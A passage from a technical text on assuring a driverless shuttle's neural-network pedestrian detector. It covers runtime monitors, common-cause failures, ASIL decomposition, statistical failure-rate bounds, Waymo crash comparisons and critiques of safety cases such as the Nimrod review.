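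### Monitors and runtime uncertainty

A monitor can check the network's input, output or internal state. An input monitor flags images unlike the training data, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did. An output monitor might flag a pedestrian detection that disappears in the middle of the street. Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network is, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A network may, for example, confidently classify a pedestrian as pavement in every frame.

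To reduce the failure rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, a monitor would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 misses in time. A monitor that catches 90% leaves a rate of 10⁻⁴, which is still 100 times the limit. The share it catches is also hard to measure, because a test set of 10,000 encounters contains only about ten misses. If the monitor is a network trained on the same images, it may overlook the same people.

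In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine the network's uncertainty with information about its surroundings. Their example is a self-parking car. They build a fault tree from a hazard analysis, tracing a collision with a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. Experts fill in the tables, and simulation data can refine them.

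The method adds estimates of how complete the training data are and how adequate the tests were. It measures the detector's uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the detector several times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, to see how much the answers vary. During driving, the Bayesian network uses the current weather, road type and speed to calculate how much confidence to place in the detector.

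Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a simulator with changing weather, where it produced a confidence value. They don't report whether that value fell before the detector missed a person, or how often it fell without cause. The paper shows that engineers can build such a monitor, but gives no basis for claiming that it reduces risk.

Some of the inputs are also questionable. The method measures data completeness as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so 1,000 nearly identical images of one relevant crossing would score 100%. The paper also gives rules, learned from simulation, for when the car is within its operational design domain. In some dry conditions, these rules classify a car travelling at 60 km/h as both inside and outside that domain.

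### Two channels and a common cause

Suppose the developer adds a lidar channel to the cameras, each channel fails in 10⁻³ of critical encounters, and the shuttle brakes if either one detects the pedestrian. If the failures are independent, both channels miss the pedestrian in 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of encounters, which is exactly the limit. The argument is appealing because a rate of 10⁻³ is far easier to test than one of 10⁻⁶.

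A common-cause failure occurs when both channels fail for the same reason. If *p* is each channel's failure rate and a share β of those failures has a common cause, the joint rate is approximately:

*P* = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β = 5%, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 50 times the budget, and the shuttle would hit a pedestrian about once in 200,000 operating hours instead of once in 10 million.

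| Failure rate of each channel | Share with a common cause | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| **10⁻³** | **5%** | **5 × 10⁻⁵** | **50** |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |

If two redundant channels each have a failure probability of 10⁻³, independent failures alone use up a budget of 10⁻⁶, leaving no room for common-cause failures. If common causes account for 5% of each channel's failures, each channel's failure probability has to fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to meet that budget.

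Using different types of sensors helps in some conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a radar that keeps measuring distances while direct sunlight blinds the camera. But a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the vehicle combines them, and a calibration fault can misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor still appears healthy. Reflective and transparent objects can cause problems for both cameras and lidar, according to a joint hazard analysis cited in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024). Adding a second neural network is not guaranteed to help either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested whether networks fail independently on simple classification tasks and concluded that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem.

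### What evidence of independence would look like

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* says that before splitting a test target between channels, the developer has to verify that the channels are independent or include their dependence in the statistical model. For the shuttle, engineers would list everything the two channels share, from the power supply, clock and mounting bracket to the training data and the people who labelled them. They could then remove some of this overlap, for example by having separate teams label the data under separate rules, as TR 5469 suggests.

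Engineers also need to measure how often the channels fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera detector and a lidar detector object by object and relates their disagreements to the object's attributes. This can show where one sensor makes up for the other. But if both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the comparison shows no disagreement, so engineers also need a separate record of which pedestrians were present.

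The most useful figure is how often the lidar misses a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 1,000 camera failures. If 5% of camera failures have a cause that also makes the lidar fail, it happens about once in 20, so 100 camera failures would very probably reveal the dependence. Collecting 100 camera failures on the route would take about a million operating hours, so engineers would have to stage crossings in conditions where the camera fails.

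The choice of test conditions can bias the result. Low sun makes the camera fail but hardly affects the lidar, so a test with only low-sun crossings would make the channels look more independent than they are. The engineers should add heavy rain, fog, glass and partly hidden people. Even then, the test covers only the common causes the engineers thought to stage. Showing that the lidar also fails in fewer than 0.1% of camera failures would take thousands of camera failures.

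### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 covers redundancy through ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with redundant requirements, each of which is enough to achieve the safety goal, and may then develop the parts to lower ASILs. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the examples of splitting ASIL D into two ASIL B components and ASIL C into an A and a B. The shuttle's ASIL D requirement to detect the pedestrian could become two ASIL B requirements, one for the cameras and one for the lidar. The standard also permits a split into D and QM. That split would suit a conventional braking function that bounds the network, provided that the function can meet the safety goal alone.

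The parts must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, both requirements keep the original ASIL. If one power supply feeds the cameras and the lidar, and its failure disables both, the developer has to develop both channels to ASIL D or separate the supplies. Independence can also change during operation, for instance if the lidar software moves to the cameras' computer after a fault. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on verifying the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems at run time.

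Decomposition reduces the rigour of development required for each part, but it does not establish how often a network misses pedestrians. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains the rules for decomposition and for analysing dependent failures, and excludes nominal performance from its scope. Two ASIL B channels could satisfy those rules and still both miss people behind glass. The developer therefore needs a separate argument for the 10⁻⁶ figure.

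### Safe stops and false alarms

Each of these architectures needs a safe response when something goes wrong. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function switches off. A driverless shuttle must keep steering and braking until it stops, so the fallback needs its own power and connection to the brakes. It also can't rely on the failed camera network to find a clear place at the kerb.

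Unnecessary stops are dangerous too. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 and the shuttle brakes each time. At 36,000 frames an hour, it would make 3.6 unnecessary stops an hour, or 36 for every critical encounter. If one such stop in a million seriously injured a passenger, the injury rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 36 times the budget for pedestrian collisions from missed detections. The shuttle could slow down at the first sign of uncertainty and brake hard only if a second check confirmed the danger, but slowing down would lengthen journeys and waiting for confirmation would use up stopping distance.

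The rule for combining channels involves a similar trade-off. If either channel can trigger the brakes, their false alarms add up. If both must agree, false alarms become rarer, but a miss by either channel causes a failure, so the failure rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻³. With three independent channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the shuttle would fail in about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, still three times the limit. The safety case has to include the harm from unnecessary stops as well as from missed pedestrians.

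### Sorting uses of AI under TR 5469

TR 5469 offers an example scheme for deciding how much assurance a use of AI needs. It classifies each use by its role in the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The camera network triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network reports dirty lenses to the control room |
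| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates part of the braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned planner affects how often a conventional emergency brake has to act |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network counts passengers on a separate computer |

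TR 5469 also divides the technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards fully cover Class I. They cover Class II only in part, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when the report appeared in 2024. One component can span several classes, since the software libraries that run a network may be Class I while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

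A conventional function that effectively bounds the camera network could move the network from A1 to C, because the network's failure would no longer be critical to acceptable risk. That change wouldn't be enough for a Class III network, because the scheme has no accepted methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. Level D is the only level where existing risk reduction concepts suffice for every class, and the only one where the AI may keep learning during operation. The developer therefore has to argue that its network belongs in Class II and name the additional methods.

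TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 1 became a registered project in May 2024 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC's entry for Part 3).

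## Estimating the residual failure rate

A second channel, a monitor or a lower speed can make the shuttle less dependent on its camera network, but the developer still has to estimate how often the complete system fails to brake for a pedestrian. The obvious method is to run the shuttle and count failures. A good shuttle will probably have none during the test, so the developer has to work out what failure rate they can claim after seeing no failures.

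### The zero-failure bound

Suppose failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ per operating hour. The probability of completing *T* hours without one is exp(−λ*T*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

By the same rule, if the system handles *n* representative encounters without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per encounter. A test set of 10,000 encounters without a failure therefore gives an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the 10⁻⁶ allowed for the shuttle.

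Showing on the road that the shuttles meet the budget of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour would require 3 × 10⁷ hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years to accumulate those hours. A single collision would raise the upper limit on the collision rate to about 4.7/*T*, where *T* is the total hours driven, and extend the test to 95 years.

A shuttle that just meets the budget will probably fail this test. At a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, the developer should expect three collisions in 3 × 10⁷ hours and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. A shuttle twice as safe as the budget requires would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

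Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Starting from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, they found that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so a fleet would still have to drive roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a death.

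This problem predates automated driving. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if engineers know nothing else about a program, *T* hours without a failure give only an even chance of another *T* hours without one. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year for life-critical software. Testing a single system against a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, typical of aircraft, would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem, because showing that the channels fail independently takes just as much testing.

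### Adding evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure bound does not take into account anything the developer knew before testing. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers can defend a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they instead supply one or two statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

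For the shuttle, suppose the developer can justify 90% confidence that the collision rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the budget. The least favourable distribution places that 90% exactly at 10⁻⁸. It places the other 10% just above 10⁻⁷, because a shuttle that barely violates the budget is the hardest kind of bad shuttle to expose. After *T* hours without a collision, the confidence that the shuttle meets the budget is at least:

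*C* = θ exp(−ε*T*) ÷ [θ exp(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pT*)]

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is 10⁻⁸ and *p* is 10⁻⁷. The driving required to reach 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁸ per hour | Collision-free hours to reach 95% | Years with 100 shuttles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 65 |
| 80% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 35 |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁶ | 17 |
| 94% | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 4 |

The method saves decades of driving, but only for a developer who was nearly convinced at the start. A year without a collision raises confidence from 90% to only 90.4%, so a reviewer should spend far more time on where the 90% came from than on the driving record.

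Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that the necessary prior knowledge is difficult to gather for machine learning. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to 10⁻⁷ per critical encounter, but the clean test set of 10,000 encounters supports a rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The developer would have to justify the remaining factor of 3,000 with arguments about the design, the data and the second channel.

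### Testing where failures are likely

Scenario-based estimation extends the earlier low-sun calculation to every condition, multiplying each failure rate *p*ₛ by the condition's share *w*ₛ of critical encounters:

λ = Σ *w*ₛ × *p*ₛ

Engineers can stage rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The table divides the shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁶ among three conditions. The share for heavy rain is invented, and the share for low sun comes from the new timetable.

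| Condition | Share of critical encounters | Part of the limit | Highest acceptable rate in that condition | Clean tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low sun ahead | 1 in 5,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 |
| Heavy rain | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Everything else | About 99 in 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 million |

The number of low-sun tests becomes manageable, but ordinary conditions now need more tests than the 3 million that the undivided limit would require. At one staged crossing a minute, the tests in ordinary conditions would take seven years without a break. The developer saves effort only by arguing from other evidence that failures in ordinary conditions are rare. The weights are a further assumption. If late-running shuttles meet low sun in one encounter in 500, low sun contributes ten times as much to the overall failure rate as planned. Burton adds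 that the estimate must be more exact when the target rate is lower, so an error in the weights that hardly matters at 10⁻³ can determine the result at 10⁻⁶.

Importance sampling applies the same idea inside a simulator. The simulator generates dangerous encounters far more often than they really occur, and the developer scales each failure down to compensate. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out from behind a van at short range, and the simulator makes this happen in half of 10,000 encounters. Each failure in those encounters then counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 1/500. Five such failures give an estimate of 5 ÷ 500 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure in a hundred runs of that size.

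The estimate looks precise because the developer chose which danger to simulate often. The other 5,000 encounters had no failures, so by the zero-failure bound their failure rate could be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁴. The method also needs the real frequency of each danger and a simulator that produces the same failures as real streets do.

*TeraSim* (2025) shows how much a simulated crash rate depends on what the simulation includes. It ran the open-source driving software Autoware Universe through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. But the simulator gave the software the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate covers the software's planning and omits crashes that missed detections would cause.

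### Near misses and extrapolation

A developer can also count near misses. Suppose the shuttle has 1,000 near misses for every collision. The budget then allows 10⁻⁴ near misses per hour, and 30,000 hours without one would be enough to support the claim that the shuttle meets that limit. The fleet would log those hours in about three weeks.

The estimate depends on the ratio of 1,000, which the developer cannot measure without collisions. A ratio from human drivers may not apply. A distracted driver often looks up late and brakes hard, which produces a near miss, but a network that never detects a particular pedestrian gives no such warning. Retraining could remove most of the late detections and leave the complete misses, which would lower the near-miss rate without changing the collision rate.

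Extreme-value extrapolation uses the size of the margin as well. For each encounter, engineers record how much time the shuttle had to spare when it detected the pedestrian. They fit a curve to the smallest margins and extend it to zero, the point at which a collision occurs. If the margin falls below 1 second in one encounter out of 100, and each further 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer, a margin of zero occurs in 10⁻⁷ of encounters. If each tenfold drop takes 0.3 seconds instead, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 50 times higher and well over the limit. Engineers may not be able to tell from the data which curve is right, because so few encounters have very small margins. The extrapolation also assumes that complete misses have the same causes as late detections.

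### A reliability model for classifiers

Dong and colleagues developed a model that could supply some of the missing prior knowledge. It estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. The inputs follow the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in service. The model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and adds up their contributions:

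λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. The formula resembles scenario-based estimation, but each cell contains only slight variations of one input.

Each cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues choose the size by measuring the distance between differently labelled examples in the data. They then estimate Opᵢ by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution, and λᵢ by testing random points from the cell. Finally, they combine the uncertainties of all the cells into an upper limit.

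In the simplest example, a classifier labels points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. Its average error across the cells is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises this to 0.49%, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the data are also dense.

However, the classifier's error on the test set is 1.80%. The model assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if the test set does too, both figures estimate the same probability and should be close. Dong and colleagues take the low average across the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. The average could also be low because the model takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct in any cell without labelled data, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. If the shuttle's network missed a pedestrian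 in every frame, and those frames fell in such a cell, the model would count no errors.

The upper limit may also be wrong. The paper gives a 97.5% limit of 0.4899% and a variance of 0.000004, but its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.88%. The printed limit matches a calculation without the square root, so either the paper labels standard errors as variances or the limit is much too low.

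Images have far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of small regions around reconstructed images. They tried this on two robots:

| Robot | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | Recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, in a wave tank | Training on deliberately altered images made the detector more robust and lowered its estimated error rate |
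| Real ground vehicle | Recognise five kinds of traffic sign | The same training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to 0.81 and may have made the detector less reliable |

The second result supports their view that reliability depends on both robustness and performance on new images. A robustness score alone could have led the team to choose the worse detector. But the case studies don't compare the estimates with failures counted over a long period of operation, so they don't show whether the model predicts a robot's failure rate.

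For the shuttle, the model has two further gaps. It treats successive inputs as independent, but the shuttle's misses cluster in particular encounters. It also covers only classification, and Dong and colleagues leave detection timing, location and tracking to future work. The developer could use the model to find places where errors and heavy use coincide, but not to support a claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter.

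### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough for direct comparisons with human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. They derive the human rates from police-reported crashes and mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the results include 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

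Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The newer figures are the company's own. The intervals below follow from the crash counts if the human benchmark is exact:

| Type of crash | Waymo, approximate count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
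| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash, front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so any challenge to them has to rest on faults in the comparison. The human benchmark for injury crashes is corrected for the 32% that go unreported to police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably understates Waymo's reduction. But Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, and with a count of only three, even two or three such cases would matter.

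The human fleet also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that accounts for the old cars by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury, so better equipment explains little of the difference between Waymo and the human fleet. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

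Mismatched units can distort the result in either direction. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, counting a two-car collision once. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. According to Waymo, the national rate for 2022 is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

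The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, has independently compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports for the automated vehicles and state databases for the human drivers. They had to judge which of the federally reported crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The difference would have disappeared if they had counted about three times as many Waymo crashes.

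The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco figure. It also objects that the study counts only collisions, which omits the danger from vehicles that block ambulances or pass school buses.

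Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage. This covers every company that files federal reports, but it doesn't measure how often their vehicles crash. A fleet could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash ten times as often per mile.

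### Deaths and the next software version

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

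Waymo's results for Atlanta show that a count of zero can be weak evidence. The company lists a 100% reduction there in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It had no such crashes in 5.4 million miles, where it expected human drivers to have 1.2, but human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there without such a crash. The zero-failure bound then gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, almost 60% above the human rate of 0.22.

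Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study shows that the system could prevent many of the deaths that people cause. It can't reveal fatal crashes that only an automated vehicle would have, because records of human driving don't include them.

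The crash record is even weaker evidence about a new software version. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, so the average could look good even if one release were worse. At Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, a new release would cover 16 million miles in four weeks and, at the pooled rate, have about 11 injury crashes. A doubling would therefore probably become visible within a month. Human drivers would have only three or four crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so there is little chance of detecting a moderate change in Waymo's already low rate. The evidence would also arrive only after the release had carried passengers.

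A small fleet provides much weaker evidence. If the shuttle's developer replaces the network every six months, a fleet of 100 vehicles accumulates a total of 250,000 hours on each version. Even with no collisions, the upper limit for that version is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 120 times the budget. To count hours from earlier versions, the developer must argue that the new network is at least as safe as the old one, including around pedestrians that neither has encountered.

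## Reviewing the argument and finding its gaps

Much of the shuttle's safety case depends on reasoning that no single test can confirm, such as the argument that a new network is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Somebody other than the authors has to check that reasoning. The independent assessor under UL 4600 audits whether the case is complete and traceable, but a complete and traceable argument can still reach the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who wants to know whether it does can work in this order:

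1. For each claim, decide what observation would show that it is false. If there is none, ask the author to rewrite the claim.
2. For each inference, suppose that everything below the claim is true, and look for a way the claim could still be false.
3. Open the evidence. Check which network, computer and conditions the engineers tested, and how they counted the results.
4. List the assumptions. Find out who monitors each one and what happens if it stops being true.
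5. Write down as many defeaters as possible, then compare them with the ones the authors recorded and check the authors' answers.

Checking the inferences before the evidence saves effort. A reviewer can often check an inference in minutes, while a test report may take days, and there is no point in auditing a report that wouldn't support the claim even if all its numbers were right. It is also easier to think of new objections before reading those already answered.

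Safety-case authors can help reviewers by listing their own doubts at the assurance claim points. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, describes a scheme in which the author must name the remaining doubts at each point and explain why they are too small to matter. If no doubts are listed, the reviewer should examine the argument more closely.

### A claim about rain

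Suppose the shuttle's safety case contains the claim "the detector meets its requirement in rain". The evidence is a report on 300,000 test encounters in heavy rain without a failure. (The test results and remedies in this example are invented.)

The claim is too vague to test because it specifies neither the requirement nor the amount of rain. The developer had earlier divided the limit among conditions, allowing the network to fail in at most one in 100,000 critical encounters in heavy rain. The author rewrites the claim with that figure and defines heavy rain as more than 4 millimetres an hour. A test of 300,000 encounters without a failure would support the figure by the zero-failure bound, if the encounters are independent and resemble the real ones.

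The reviewer then reads in the report that the engineers filmed 3,000 crossings in dry weather and used software to add 100 patterns of rain to each. Another problem turns up in the logs of earlier test drives, where the network missed a woman under an umbrella.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The reviewer has found both kinds:

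| Defeater | Kind | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a wet day, the network missed a woman under an umbrella in 12 successive frames | Rebutting | Retrain the network with more umbrellas and test it on new people |
| The artificial rain leaves no drops on the lens and no reflections on the road | Undercutting | Test on recordings made in real rain |
| The 300,000 encounters show only 3,000 different crossings | Undercutting | Claim less for the network and run the shuttle less in heavy rain |

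The repeated crossings weaken the support for the claimed failure rate the most. If the network detects a pedestrian through one pattern of rain, it will probably detect the same pedestrian through the other 99. The report may therefore provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent tests, which support a failure rate of only 10⁻³, or 100 times the requirement. Adding more rain patterns would add little evidence.

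To answer the other two defeaters, the developer retrains the network and sends out a car with a human driver and the shuttle's cameras. In heavy rain, the car records 3,000 different pedestrians crossing the route, many with umbrellas, and the network detects every one in time. But this again supports only a failure rate of 10⁻³, and recording 300,000 pedestrians would take far too long. The developer therefore fits rain gauges and suspends the service in heavy rain. Only shuttles caught between stops keep running, which cuts the share of critical encounters that occur in heavy rain from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Heavy rain then contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate, which equals the part of the limit set aside for it.

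The author now claims at most one failure in 1,000 critical encounters in heavy rain. This claim depends on an assumption about how rarely the shuttle drives in such rain, so the developer needs a safety performance indicator to track that assumption, such as the share of operating hours when the gauge reads above 4 millimetres. People who cross in front of a car they have seen may also differ from people who run into the road with their hoods up, and the developer has to record this remaining doubt and decide whether it matters.

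### The Nimrod safety case

A Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. He led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, which reported in 2009.

The Nimrod's safety case took almost four years to write, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved treated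 it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

The shuttle's developer could easily make the same mistake after a few years without a collision, although that record would be far too little to show that the shuttles meet their budget. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so independence is not enough if the reviewer never reads the evidence.

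Defenders of safety cases reply that the method was sound and the authors failed to apply it. The inquiry supports them. It found that a case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's 2014 presentation *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave*. The defence is fair, but if defenders always blame the authors for a failure, no accident could ever show that the method is at fault.

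### Leveson's critique

Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) sums up two of her objections. The first is that the author of a safety case starts by presuming the system is safe enough, and so is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. The second is that companies write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence much.

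In the shuttle example, the bias might lead an engineer who has to show that the detector works in rain to look for rain tests that it passed, while an engineer who has to show that it doesn't work would read through the logs and find the umbrella.

According to Andrew Rae, Leveson has also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into its authors' way of thinking, when the regulator ought to be their adversary. Rae was writing in a mailing-list exchange with Peter Ladkin, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). Ladkin asked why, if this bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft for compliance. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), one participant allowed that wrong verdicts might be more common under safety cases but objected to calling this confirmation bias. A message in the same thread points out that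 some companies present the same case for the same equipment both in civil aviation, which certifies aircraft without safety cases, and in industries that require them. Its author saw no difference in how the assessors worked.

These replies are the impressions of experienced people, and they concern assessors, so they do little to answer the worry about people who write safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

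Habli, Alexander and Hawkins favour safety cases, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* they too concede the point about bias. They reject the idea that companies always write the case at the end of development. That is a fair correction, though late arguments are common enough in the car industry that Loba and colleagues complained about them in 2026. Confirmation bias is the harder of Leveson's two objections to fix, because starting the case early doesn't change what its writers hope to find.

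### Assurance 2.0 and its stopping rule

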